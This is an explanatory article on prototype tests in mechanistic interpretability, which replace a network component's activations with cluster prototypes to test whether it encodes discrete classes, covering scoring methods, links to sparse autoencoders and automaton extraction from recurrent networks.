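# Using prototype activations to test whether a neural network component encodes discrete classes

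## What does it mean for a network component to encode discrete classes?

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output by passing lists of numbers through many stages of arithmetic. Training sets the parameters, and nobody specifies what each stage is for. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of these inner workings, sometimes conclude that one component of a network sorts its inputs into a few internal classes, and that the rest of the network depends only on which class an input falls into. A prototype test checks this conclusion. The researcher finds a small set of representative internal states, replaces the component's actual state with the best match while the network runs, and measures how much of the network's behaviour stays the same.

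### Components, activations and substitution

A component is any part of a network whose output a researcher can read and replace. Its activation is the vector of numbers that it produces for one input. Most of the work on language models concerns the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer handles text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer's work as two additions to this vector. With the rescaling steps left out, they are:

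h′ = h + attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention term is a sum over several attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another's. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. After ten layers, the residual stream equals the initial encoding of the input plus everything the heads and MLPs of those layers have added. An attention head, an MLP layer and the residual stream at one layer all count as components.

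A component affects the output only through what it passes on, so a researcher can find out what its activation contributes by changing that activation during a run. In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), a researcher runs a language model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the output of one MLP layer. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", replaces that layer's output with the saved one, and measures how far the prediction moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". In this kind of substitution, everything before the replaced output runs as usual, and everything after it uses the new vector. Researchers also substitute zeros or the component's average activation over a dataset. A prototype test substitutes a vector that stands in for a group of activations.

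A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate model that learns a large dictionary of vectors and rebuilds each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them, whereas a prototype replaces the whole activation with one fixed vector.

### The class claim

Let f(x) be the component's activation for an input x. Let g(x, a) be the network's output when it runs on x with the component's activation set to a. The input has to appear in g because other components still carry information about x past the one under study. (*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) defines the same operation for any component of a network.) The class claim is then that there is a rule c, which assigns every input to one of k classes, and a set of prototypes p₁ to pₖ, one for each class, such that

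g(x, p(c(x))) ≈ g(x, f(x))

for nearly all inputs of interest, where p(c(x)) is the prototype of the class that x belongs to.

The claim that a component encodes discrete classes is definite only once we specify the set of inputs, how to measure the difference between outputs, and the number of classes, k. If k equals the number of inputs, each activation can be its own prototype, so the claim holds for any component. If later layers don't use the component's activations, a single prototype is enough. Replacing every activation with the dataset average is in effect a prototype test with k = 1. The interesting cases are those where using one prototype changes the outputs substantially but using a modest number barely changes them.

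*Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents a more general theory that includes this idea, a theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a complicated one. It uses a function to map the values of a group of low-level variables to the values of one high-level variable. For a network component, the low-level values are the numbers in its activation, and the high-level variable is the class label.

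Suppose a component's activation has only two numbers, and the inputs are the names of six months. The table shows four invented sets of activations.

| Month | Discrete classes | Graded quantity | Two yes/no properties | Closed curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | (4.1, 0.9) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| March | (3.9, 1.0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.87) |
| May | (1.0, 4.1) | (3, 3) | (1, 0) | (−0.5, 0.87) |
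| July | (0.9, 3.9) | (5, 5) | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| September | (1.1, 4.0) | (4, 4) | (0, 1) | (−0.5, −0.87) |
| November | (4.0, 1.1) | (2, 2) | (0, 1) | (0.5, −0.87) |

In the "discrete classes" column, the activations for January, March and November lie close to (4, 1), and those for the other three months lie close to (1, 4). If the later network outputs "coat" when the first number is larger and "no coat" otherwise, replacing each activation with the nearer of these two points changes no output, so the class claim holds with k = 2.

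### What a component might carry instead

The "graded quantity" column places the months on a straight line from coldest to warmest, and the later network estimates the temperature from the position on that line. Replacing the activations with two prototypes, (1, 1) for the colder three months and (4, 4) for the warmer three, distorts these estimates. November and May are one step apart in the real activations but three steps apart after substitution. If a quantity spreads evenly over a range of length L, k evenly placed prototypes leave a largest error of L/(2k). Doubling the number of prototypes therefore halves the error, and because the error shrinks gradually, no particular k stands out as the number of classes.

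In the "two yes/no properties" column, the first number records whether the month falls in the first half of the year and the second whether its name contains the letter r. Four prototypes reproduce these activations exactly, so the class claim is true here, but describing the activations this way is inefficient. Ten independent properties would need 1,024 prototypes and twenty would need more than a million, while ten or twenty directions would describe the same activations completely. A list of prototypes also leaves out the regular relation between the classes. Adding (0, 1) turns May's activation into January's and July's into September's. A later layer can use one property without the other.

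Language models may encode very many properties this way. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that if only a few features are active for any one input, a single layer can store exponentially many features in its number of neurons, in a form the next layer can easily use. Such activations are well suited to an SAE but poorly suited to a list of prototypes, which needs an entry for every combination of features that occurs.

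The "closed curve" column puts the six months at equal distances around a circle, in calendar order. Six prototypes again reproduce everything, and we cannot distinguish a circle from six separate classes using these six inputs alone. We need an input that falls between them. If February produces (0.87, 0.5), halfway along the arc from January to March, and the later network treats it as a time of year between the two, the circle is the better description. A prototype shared by January and March would lie at (0.75, 0.43), which is in February's direction and represents neither month correctly.

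Researchers have found curves of this sort in real models. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes a language model whose count of characters lies along a continuous curve. Ten features divide the curve, but for most counts two of them are active, and blending two or three neighbouring features gives a high-quality reconstruction of 150 points. Treating the ten features as ten classes would ignore this blending. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes a model whose beliefs about a numerical quantity lie on surfaces so curved that no single straight direction tracks the quantity over its whole range.

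If you average a language model's activations for each day of the week, the seven averages fall around a circle in calendar order. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested whether activations also fall between those averages, as they might on a continuous ring. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, sentences that combined a day with a clock time, since late Monday might lie part of the way to Tuesday. The time of day moved the activation around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, about as much as irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. In ordinary web text, the activations formed seven clusters once the researchers had subtracted the shift that the surrounding words gave to all seven days alike. These results favour seven classes over a ring, though the researchers point out that weekdays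 are already a discrete set and may be unusually prone to look discrete.

One of their results also shows that the alternatives can mix. When a sentence was less certain about the day ("Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday"), the activation at its full stop mostly stayed in line with one of the two days but moved towards the centre of the circle. At an even split, it was 21 to 27 per cent closer to the centre than in a sentence that was certain of one day. The direction behaves like a class and the distance from the centre like a graded quantity, so seven fixed prototypes would capture the day but not the degree of certainty.

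### Bunching, use and names

People who say a component encodes classes may mean any of three things. The geometric claim is that its activations form bunches with gaps between them. The functional claim is that later layers use only the class, which is what the formula above expresses. The semantic claim is that the classes match categories people can name. Each claim can be true without the others, though they often occur together. All three are true in the coat example, where the months form two bunches, the later network needs only the bunch, and "cold months" and "warm months" are ordinary categories.

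The functional claim can be false even when the activations form tight bunches. This would happen if the "discrete classes" activations stayed the same but the later network's output depended on the sum of the two numbers. The sums are 5.0 for January, 4.9 for March, 5.1 for May, September and November, and 4.8 for July. Both prototypes sum to exactly 5, so substitution would remove the small differences that affect the output and keep the large difference between the bunches, which has no effect. If March and May also traded activations, the bunches would be just as tight, but January, May and November have no obvious category in common, so only the geometric claim would hold.

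The same mismatch can occur in real networks. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes directions in activation space along which inputs differ but which cannot affect the output, because the weights that follow multiply them by zero. Even a meaningful arrangement of activations can be unused in a given computation. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B arranges the months in a circle. Their interventions suggest that it answers "what month is six months after August?" by adding six and eight to get fourteen around layer 18, as it would for plain numbers, and converting fourteen into February in later layers, rather than by moving around the circle.

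The functional claim can hold without bunching. In the "graded quantity" column, the months are evenly spaced. If the later network outputs one word when the two numbers add up to less than 5 and another word otherwise, two prototypes preserve every output, although a plot of the activations would show no sign of two classes. If the months sat along the line in some arbitrary order, the classes would have no name either. This could happen in trained networks since, as Barez and colleagues note, a network may rely on units of information for which people have no description. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) report threshold-like behaviour in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*. As they moved an activation in small steps from the value one prompt produces to the value a dissimilar prompt produces, the output hardly changed near either end and jumped in between.

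The semantic claim can hold on its own. If the activations form the same evenly spaced line and the later network again estimates temperature, cutting the line in the middle separates cold months from warm ones, so a researcher can find a familiar category in the activations. But the line has no gap at the cut, and the later network responds to every step on either side of it.

An early experiment shows how easily evidence for one claim can be mistaken for evidence for another. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman trained a small recurrent network, one that receives its own previous internal state along with each new word, to predict the next word in a stream of 10,000 sentences such as "woman smash plate". He coded each of the 29 words in the vocabulary as an arbitrary vector that had nothing in common with the others, so the coding didn't indicate which words were alike. After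 training, he recorded the network's hidden state, a vector of 150 numbers, for every word in the stream, averaged the vectors for each word, and grouped the averages by similarity. Although the network had never received any category labels, nouns and verbs formed separate branches. The verbs divided further by whether they took an object, and the nouns divided into animate and inanimate.

This is good evidence for the semantic claim and somewhat weaker evidence for the geometric one. The geometric evidence is weaker because grouping points into a tree produces a tree even when the points are evenly spread, and because Elman described some of the boundaries as soft. He also relayed a warning that averaging over contexts might alone create the groups, even in an untrained network, because words of the same kind follow similar words. When he instead grouped all the individual hidden states,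 no occurrence of a word landed in another word's branch. *Finding Linguistic Structure with Recurrent Neural Networks*, a later study of such networks, found that many measures of similarity gave much the same clusters, and that the clusters seemed to be implicit in the statistics of the training sequences.

Elman did not test the functional claim in this analysis, since he recorded hidden states and did not replace them. His results give a reason to doubt it for classes as broad as "noun". Within the branch for "boy", occurrences at the start of a sentence mostly grouped apart from those at the end. The network needed that distinction to predict the next word, because a noun that opens a sentence is followed by a verb, while a noun that closes one is followed by the noun that opens the next. Its predictions came close to the true frequencies of the next word, so the distinction must have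 affected the output, and a single prototype for all nouns would have erased it.

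## How is a prototype test carried out?

A prototype test adds the step that Elman's analysis lacked: it replaces the activations and measures what happens to the output. The researcher

1. chooses a component and a set of inputs,
2. records the component's activations on some of those inputs,
3. fits k prototypes to the recorded activations,
4. fixes the assignment rule, which decides which prototype replaces which activation,
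5. runs the network on the remaining inputs with the prototypes in place,
6. scores the result, and
7. repeats steps 3 to 6 for other values of k.

### Choosing the component and the inputs

The choice of component determines how much information each prototype must contain. If a prototype replaces the output of one attention head, the rest of the residual stream still reaches the later layers. If it replaces the whole residual stream at some layer, it must contain everything the network has computed at that token so far. The residual stream will therefore usually need many more prototypes than a single head.

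The choice of inputs matters just as much. If a researcher records activations only at the names of months, the test covers only months. With ordinary text, the largest differences between activations may have little to do with the classes in question. Many language models produce massive activations, which are values in a few dimensions that are far larger than the rest, often at the first token. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that these values caused 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variance in the middle layers of ten models to lie along a single direction. Leaving out the first token cut that direction's share from 97 to 3 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B, but it stayed at 99.7 per cent in Qwen-2.5-7B. Prototypes fitted to such activations may do little more than mark positions along that direction.

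Prototypes should be scored on different inputs from those used to fit them, because a large set of prototypes can memorise the activations it was fitted to. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which evaluates SAEs by substitution, scores them on 1,000 passages of 128 tokens that supplied no activations for training.

### Four ways to fit prototypes

The most common method is k-means clustering. Given recorded activations a₁ to aₙ, it looks for k prototypes and a division of the activations into k groups that make the total squared error as small as possible:

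Σᵢ ‖aᵢ − p(cᵢ)‖²

Here cᵢ is the group that activation i belongs to, p(cᵢ) is that group's prototype, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. The usual algorithm starts with k guessed prototypes, puts each activation in the group of the nearest prototype, moves each prototype to the average of its group, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. Neither step can increase the error, but the algorithm can stop at a solution that isn't the best, and where it stops depends on the initial guesses, so researchers run it several times. *FlashHead* (2026), which clusters a language model's token vectors to speed up the model's final step, rebuilt all 8,016 clusters five times and found that the model's benchmark scores barely changed.

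A variant groups activations by direction and ignores their length. The resulting centroids all have length one, so *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) rescales each to the average length of the activations in its group.

A centroid may be a vector that the network never produces. For example, if the months lie on a circle, the average of January and March falls inside it, where there are no real activations. Later layers may respond badly to such a vector even if the classes are right. To avoid this, a researcher can require every prototype to be an exemplar, a real activation from the recorded set, and minimise the same squared error under that restriction. Rumbelow (2026), in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead fixes a distance and adds a new exemplar whenever an activation is further than that from all the existing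 ones. Exemplars fit less closely than centroids. The mean squared distance from a randomly chosen member of a group to all the group's members is, on average, exactly twice that from the group's mean. An exemplar also reflects the peculiarities of the one input that produced it.

A researcher who already has proposed classes, such as cold and warm months, does not need to search for groups. The prototype for each class is the average activation over the inputs with that label, which minimises the squared error for those fixed groups. The mix of inputs within a class matters, since an average taken mostly over sentences about January will represent January better than November. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) dealt with a similar problem when computing a single average activation by using 50 trials from each of four outcomes (the model correctly or wrongly accepting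 or rejecting an answer), so that the average would not lean towards any one outcome.

These three methods look only at the activations. The fourth uses gradient descent to find prototypes that preserve the network's output, for example by minimising

average over x of KL( g(x, f(x)) ‖ g(x, p(c(x))) )

KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and is zero only when the two are identical. The researcher keeps the network's parameters fixed and runs the network with the prototypes in place. They then calculate how a small change to each prototype would alter the divergence, and adjust the prototypes accordingly.

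*Optimal ablation for interpretability* does this for k = 1. It starts from the average activation and searches for the constant vector that keeps the outputs closest to the original ones. The researchers tested it on the language model GPT-2 small, using sentences that the model has to complete with the right name. For the median component, the best constant did 33 per cent as much damage as the average activation. The average is the best single prototype by squared error, so the vector that best fits the activations can be quite different from the one that best preserves the model's behaviour.

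Training for behaviour can preserve a model's output while changing how its later layers produce it. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) saw signs of this in SAEs in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. They trained one SAE to rebuild the activations at layer 6 of GPT-2 small and another to preserve the model's output. Each raised the model's loss by about 0.14 when its output replaced the original activations. The second SAE needed only 27.5 active features per token, against 69.4 for the first, but it led to activations in later layers that were much further from the originals, so the model seems to have reached similar outputs by a different route. When the researchers also penalised errors in the later layers' activations, those activations stayed much closer to the originals and the SAE still needed only 36.8 features per token. Prototypes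 trained on output alone could also change what the later layers do, so a good score for them is weaker evidence about how the network normally works.

### The assignment rule

Once the prototypes exist, the researcher can assign them in two ways. One is to choose the prototype nearest to the real activation. This tests whether a short code is enough, since a choice among 16 prototypes conveys only four bits of information about the activation. The other is to choose the prototype with a rule about the input, such as "November to March is cold", without looking at the activation. This also tests whether the proposed classes are the right ones.

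The six months from the coat example show the difference. Suppose a researcher wrongly proposes that the component separates the first half of the year from the second. Averaging the "discrete classes" activations over each half gives the prototypes (3, 2) and (2, 3). If each month is assigned the prototype for its half of the year, May receives (3, 2) and the network wrongly outputs "coat", while November receives (2, 3) and the network wrongly outputs "no coat". The other four outputs are correct. But if each activation is assigned to the nearest prototype, May receives (2, 3), November receives (3, 2), and all six outputs are correct. Both tests use the same prototypes, but the nearest-prototype rule hides the researcher's mistake because it chooses the prototype using the activation, which already encodes the true class.

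Running both tests with the same k helps locate a problem. If the nearest-prototype test succeeds and the input-rule test fails, a short code exists but the researcher has not described what determines it. A researcher can also start from k-means clusters, study which inputs fall into each, write a rule that predicts the cluster from the input, and test that rule on new inputs.

No established example of the full procedure with class averages stands out in the literature, but *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) comes close. The study used program synthesis to automatically generate programs that predict from the text where an attention head will attend, then substituted these predictions for the head's real attention pattern. Replacing up to 30 to 40 per cent of heads this way did not significantly reduce performance on downstream tasks. As a control, the study also gave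 each head a program from the wrong category. The same kind of control is useful in prototype tests, because a good score does not support the right classes if the wrong ones score equally well.

Some components need a more complicated rule than others. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) describes heads that always attend to the current token, so a rule based only on that token can predict their attention. It contrasts them with induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current pattern. A rule for an induction head must also use the earlier text.

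### Variance explained

The first of the two main scores compares the prototypes with the activations they replace:

variance explained = 1 − Σᵢ ‖aᵢ − p(cᵢ)‖² / Σᵢ ‖aᵢ − ā‖²

where ā is the average activation. Using ā for every input gives 0 per cent, and reproducing every activation exactly gives 100 per cent. In the coat example, the squared distances from the six activations to their prototypes, (4, 1) and (1, 4), add up to 0.08, and their squared distances to the average, (2.5, 2.5), add up to 27.08. The prototypes therefore explain 99.7 per cent of the variance.

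This score counts all variation equally, whether or not the later network uses it. These prototypes still explain 99.7 per cent of the variance in the earlier variant where the later network uses only the sum of the two numbers. But they preserve no more of the network's behaviour than the average activation does, because the two numbers in each of the three vectors add up to 5.

The reverse can also happen. In this example, the network outputs "coat" when the first number is larger, as before, but each activation has a third number that the network ignores. This number is 10 in the first half of the year and −10 in the second. Prototypes made by averaging the cold months and the warm months, and assigned by label, explain only 15 per cent of the variance but preserve all six outputs. K-means with k = 2 splits the year into halves because most of the variance is between them. Its prototypes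 explain 96 per cent of the variance but give the wrong outputs for May and November.

The massive activations in real language models have much the same effect as this third number. Delisle and Tan show that if one direction holds a share w of the variance, the unexplained share of the total is

U = w·U₁ + (1 − w)·U_rest

where U₁ is the unexplained share along that direction and U_rest is the unexplained share of everything else. When U₁ is close to zero, U_rest is about U/(1 − w). For Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan trained SAEs that explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but left 33 per cent of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. A researcher can guard against this by reporting variance explained with the dominant direction removed.

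### Loss recovered

The second score measures behaviour. A language model's cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens, so a lower loss means better predictions. The researcher runs the model three times on the same text: with the real activations, with the prototypes, and with a baseline that removes the component's information. Then

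loss recovered = (L_baseline − L_prototypes) / (L_baseline − L_real)

Suppose the loss is 3.0 with the component intact, 4.0 when we replace its activations with their average, and 3.2 when we replace them with the prototypes. Removing the component's information raises the loss by 1.0, and using the prototypes reverses 0.8 of that increase, so the loss recovered is 80 per cent.

The result depends heavily on the baseline. Research on SAEs often substitutes zeros, as *SAEBench* (2025) does in its definition of the score. But *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for a component and need not be neutral. The average activation may not be neutral either. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* compares it to averaging the word vectors for "brilliant" and "terrible", which doesn't produce the vector for "mediocre". Here is how the 80 per cent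 changes with the baseline if the prototypes stay the same. The loss for zeros is invented, and the loss for the best constant assumes that substituting this constant does 33 per cent as much damage as substituting the average, the ratio that *Optimal ablation for interpretability* found for the median component.

| Baseline | Loss with the baseline | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 9.0 | 97% |
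| Average activation | 4.0 | 80% |
| Best constant | 3.33 | 39% |

A baseline of zeros can make even a poor replacement look good, particularly in the residual stream, where zeros wipe out everything the model has computed at a token. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) substituted the output of a very large SAE into GPT-4. Measured against zeros, the substitution recovered 98.2 per cent of the loss, yet the resulting loss was what they would expect from a model trained with only 10 per cent of the computing power used to train GPT-4. Zeros can also be the milder baseline. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that, in image-recognition networks, setting units to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their average.

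It is therefore best to report the three losses along with the percentage. The losses also show when the percentage means little. For example, if removing the component raises the loss only from 3.00 to 3.01, a tiny fluctuation can move the percentage from 20 to 80.

Another weakness of average loss is that gains and losses can cancel. A prototype may make the model better at predicting one token and worse at predicting another, so the average stays the same even though both outputs have changed. The class claim is that the outputs stay nearly the same for nearly all inputs, so the KL divergence between the original and new outputs tests it more directly. For other kinds of network, researchers can use a measure that suits the task. *Learning an Artificial Language for Knowledge-Sharing in Multilingual Translation* (2022) replaced a translation model's internal states with cluster centres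 and found that its translations scored 1.7 to 4.1 points lower on spBLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations.

### Varying the number of prototypes

A score at a single k says little because, with the best possible k-means fit, adding a prototype never reduces the variance explained on the fitting data. The researcher therefore repeats the test over a range of k and looks at the shape of the curve. These are the best possible k-means scores for two of the sets of month activations:

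| k | Discrete classes | Graded quantity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 99.7% | 77% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 91% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 94% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% |

If the activations form two real clusters, the score jumps at k = 2 and barely rises after that, whereas if they are evenly spaced, it rises gradually. A high score alone doesn't show that the classes are discrete, because here dividing evenly spaced activations into three groups gives 91 per cent.

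Real curves are harder to read because bunches may overlap, or large classes may contain smaller ones, in which case the curve can bend more than once. To judge whether a bend is meaningful, the researcher needs a null baseline, which is the same curve computed on data known to have no classes. The curve's shape also depends on the number of dimensions. Halving the typical error takes twice as many prototypes if the activations spread evenly along a line, but about 1,024 times as many if they spread evenly over ten dimensions.

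The behavioural scores need a separate curve, which may have a different shape. With k-means prototypes, loss recovered can fall as k increases, because k-means minimises squared error and the new clusters may group together inputs that later layers must process differently.

### How prototypes relate to sparse autoencoders

An SAE and a list of prototypes can be written in the same form. Both turn an activation a into a code z, a list of numbers that are mostly zero, and then rebuild the activation as

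â = Wz + b

where the columns of W are the dictionary vectors and b is a fixed vector. For k-means, z has a 1 in the position of the nearest prototype and zeros everywhere else, the columns of W are the centroids, and b is zero. An SAE allows several entries of z to be active at once, each with its own weight. *Codebook Features* (2023), which trains networks to work with a fixed set of vectors, lies between the two: it adds up several vectors but gives each a weight of one.

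*SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025) makes the relation between SAEs and k-means precise using splines, which are functions built from simple pieces. Activations with the same set of active SAE entries form a region. Within a region, an SAE's output is a linear function of the activation plus a constant, whereas k-means outputs only a constant, the centroid. SAEs therefore generalise k-means by letting the output vary within a region.

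SAEs can also have many more regions than dictionary vectors. A TopK SAE, which keeps only the m largest entries of the code, can have one region for every choice of m entries. With 20 dictionary vectors and m = 2, it can have 190 regions, while k-means with 20 vectors has 20. Even with m = 1, a TopK SAE is more flexible than k-means because the weight on its one active vector can change, so each vector covers a line of outputs instead of a single point.

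Budd and colleagues also work out the most accurate function of this piecewise kind. For an activation in region i, it has the form

â = āᵢ + Σⱼ (vᵢⱼ · (a − āᵢ)) vᵢⱼ

where āᵢ is the centroid of the region and the vectors vᵢⱼ are the directions in which the activations in that region vary most. The first term is the k-means prototype, and the sum restores part of the remainder. This function can be more accurate than an SAE, but its code has no consistent meaning, because the first number in one region's code is unrelated to the first number in another's. An SAE gives up some accuracy to use the same dictionary everywhere. In a small experiment with 100 points in three clusters on a plane, Budd and colleagues found the order their theory predicts: k-means had the largest error, the SAE a smaller one, and k-means with one extra direction per cluster the smallest.

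An SAE will therefore usually rebuild activations better than k-means with the same number of dictionary vectors, but that comparison favours the SAE because it uses more bits to describe each activation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, distinguish the number of things an explanation refers to from the number of bits needed to write it down, and the two measures give very different results here. The SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained on GPT-2 have 3,072 dictionary vectors, of which 64 are active at a time. Specifying one of 3,072 prototypes takes about 12 bits, while specifying which 64 vectors are active takes about 440 bits, before counting their weights.

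## Does the test find classes that are known to be there?

When a prototype test fails, either the component has no discrete classes or the test missed them. To judge which is more likely, researchers need positive controls, cases in which they already know the classes. The first, in the 1990s, were small recurrent networks. Later ones were transformers retrained to work through a fixed list of vectors, and a part of GPT-2 small whose workings earlier research had mapped.

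### Reading a machine off a recurrent network

A finite-state machine reads a string one symbol at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. The next state depends only on the current state and the symbol just read, and the machine accepts the string if it ends in one of the states designated as accepting. For example, a machine that accepts strings of 0s and 1s with an even number of 1s needs two states, "even so far" and "odd so far".

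A recurrent network trained on this language also reads one symbol at a time, updating a hidden state after each one. If the network classifies every string correctly, the class claim must be true with k = 2, at least when we measure only whether the network accepts. Every continuation has the same correct answer after "11" as after "0110", so swapping the two hidden states cannot change any later answer. But this argument doesn't establish where the hidden states lie, so a procedure that identifies classes by position could still miss them.

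C. Lee Giles, Christian Omlin and their colleagues developed a way to search for the states. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of rules from discrete-time recurrent neural networks*, grouped the hidden states and read a machine off the groups. In outline, the researcher

1. divides the range of each hidden unit into q equal intervals, which cuts the space of hidden states into cells,
2. makes the cell containing the network's starting state the first state of the machine,
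3. feeds the network each possible symbol from there and notes which cell it lands in, adding any new cell to the machine and saving the hidden state that reached it,
4. marks a cell as accepting if the network would accept a string that ended there,
5. repeats steps 3 and 4 from each saved hidden state until no new cells appear, and
6. merges any states that give the same answers for every continuation.

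Suppose a network for the even-number language has a single hidden unit, which starts at 0.12. Reading a 0 moves it to 0.15 and reading a 1 moves it to 0.85. From 0.85, a 0 moves it to 0.82 and a 1 moves it to 0.23. With q = 2, the procedure finds one cell below 0.5 and one above, and the machine is complete. With q = 10, the values 0.12 and 0.23 fall into different cells, so the machine has three states at first. If a 0 then moves the unit from 0.23 to 0.17 and a 1 moves it from 0.23 to 0.84, the last step merges the two lower cells and again produces the correct two-state machine.

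The saved hidden state works like an exemplar because it replaces every later hidden state that falls into its cell. The test is stricter than a single replacement because the extracted machine makes one after every symbol, so one wrong assignment can cause errors in the rest of the string.

These networks were good test cases because some had learned their languages very well. Watrous and Kuhn, in *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*, trained networks on simple languages over 0 and 1, using strings inside and outside each language. They found solutions that recognised strings of any length, and gave a method for extracting a finite-state machine. *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata*, from 1994, reports that networks trained only on short strings often classified every test string correctly, at lengths of up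 to 1,000. It concludes that the networks were emulating finite-state machines.

The main practical difficulty was choosing the cells. Different choices let Omlin and Giles extract different machines from the same network, all consistent with its training strings. The number of possible cells also grows very quickly with the number of hidden units. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) notes that the original demonstration used networks with 8 hidden units, while later networks have hundreds or thousands. Dividing the range of each of 8 units into three intervals gives 6,561 cells, but dividing the range of each of 100 units into two gives about 10³⁰. Other researchers used k-means instead of a grid, but the result then depends on k, especially if k is too small.

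### Kolen's objection

Kolen (1993) argued in *Fool's Gold* that these methods can return "illusory finite state descriptions", machines whose states the network does not have, and named two conditions under which this happens.

One problem is sensitivity to initial conditions. Suppose the hidden state is a single number between 0 and 1, and each symbol doubles it and drops the whole-number part. If we split the range into two cells at 0.5, the hidden states 0.20 and 0.21 start in the same cell and stay together for four symbols. The fifth symbol takes them to 0.40 and 0.72, which are in different cells. The extracted machine treats 0.20 and 0.21 as the same state, so it must be wrong about one of them. Halving the width of the cells only delays the error by about one symbol.

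The other condition is that discrete measurements can make a continuous process look like a machine with discrete states. Suppose the hidden state moves 100 degrees around a circle with every symbol, starting at 10 degrees, and we record only whether it is in the upper or lower half. The first nine readings fit a four-state machine that repeats "upper, upper, lower, lower", but the tenth doesn't. Cutting the circle into thirds would have suggested a different machine. In both cases, the states come from the way we cut the circle.

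The objection has a partial answer for networks that tolerate noise. Suppose a network classifies every string correctly even if we nudge its hidden state by up to ε after each symbol. Two hidden states from different classes must then be more than 2ε apart. If they weren't, we could nudge both to the point midway between them, and the network would give both the same answers from then on, even though some continuation requires different ones. The classes therefore have gaps between them, and cells less than 2ε across never mix two classes, so the procedure recovers the right machine with cells that small.

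Trained networks do not always meet this condition. In *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks* (1996), Omlin and Giles reported that networks trained to behave like finite-state machines can perform worse on long strings, and attributed this to instability in the learned states. They also gave an algorithm for constructing a network that implements a given machine, which provides a positive control that doesn't depend on the outcome of training. Das and Mozer instead built the clustering into training. Their DOLCE network treats each hidden state as one of a finite set of states plus noise, and is designed to recover that state as it runs.

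For some tasks, no finite machine is correct. In *Representation Beyond Finite States*, Wiles, Blair and Bodén agree that a recurrent network can reliably represent a machine's states as regions of its hidden space, but show that networks can also learn languages that no finite-state machine can process. A standard example is the language of strings with a run of a's followed by an equally long run of b's. Recognising it requires counting the a's without limit, so there are infinitely many classes. The grid procedure would still return a finite machine, which might agree with the network on every short string, so it is important to test the machine on longer strings than those used to build it and to check that its minimised size stops growing as the cells shrink.

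The review *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* describes how these methods developed further. In *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, Jacobsson, Frank and Federici applied a later algorithm to a network that predicts language. The method in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* has the network classify chosen strings and refines the division of the hidden space when the proposed machine and the network classify a string differently, so the cells don't have to be fixed in advance.

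### Training a transformer to use discrete codes

*Codebook Features* applied this kind of control to transformers in 2023. The researchers built a machine with 100 states, each of which leads to 10 others with equal probability. They wrote the states as two-digit numbers and trained small transformers, with four layers of four attention heads each, to predict the next digit. To predict well, the network has to infer the machine's state from the digits.

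They then forced some of the network's activations through a codebook, a learned list of vectors called codes. When a component produces an activation a, the codebook replaces it with

â = Σ cᵢ, summed over the m codes most similar to a

where similarity is the cosine of the angle between the code and the activation. With m = 1, every activation becomes a single code, as in a prototype test that assigns by direction. One choice from 10,000 codes conveys 14 bits, and a choice of eight conveys 91. By comparison, an activation with 1,024 values takes up 16,384 bits at ordinary precision. The codebooks apply to attention heads and MLP layers, whose outputs still add up in the residual stream, so the residual stream can hold many combinations of codes.

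Choosing codes makes training difficult. Gradient descent relies on how a small change to each parameter would affect the loss, but a small change to an activation usually leaves the choice of codes the same. The calculated effect on the loss is then zero, so the earlier layers get no gradient. The researchers used a standard workaround, the straight-through estimator. The network runs with the codes in place, but training calculates the gradient as if the codebook had passed the activation on unchanged, which lets the gradient reach the earlier layers. Among the codes, only the chosen ones receive a gradient. A second term in the loss pulls them towards the activations they replace. The researchers blocked this term's gradient from reaching the activations, because otherwise it damaged the network's abilities.

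The table shows how often the resulting networks moved to a state that the machine allows. Choosing states at random would succeed 10 per cent of the time.

| Where the codebooks are | Active codes (m) | Valid next states |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96.8% |
| Attention heads | 1 | 96.4% |
| Attention heads and MLP layers | 1 | 63.7% |
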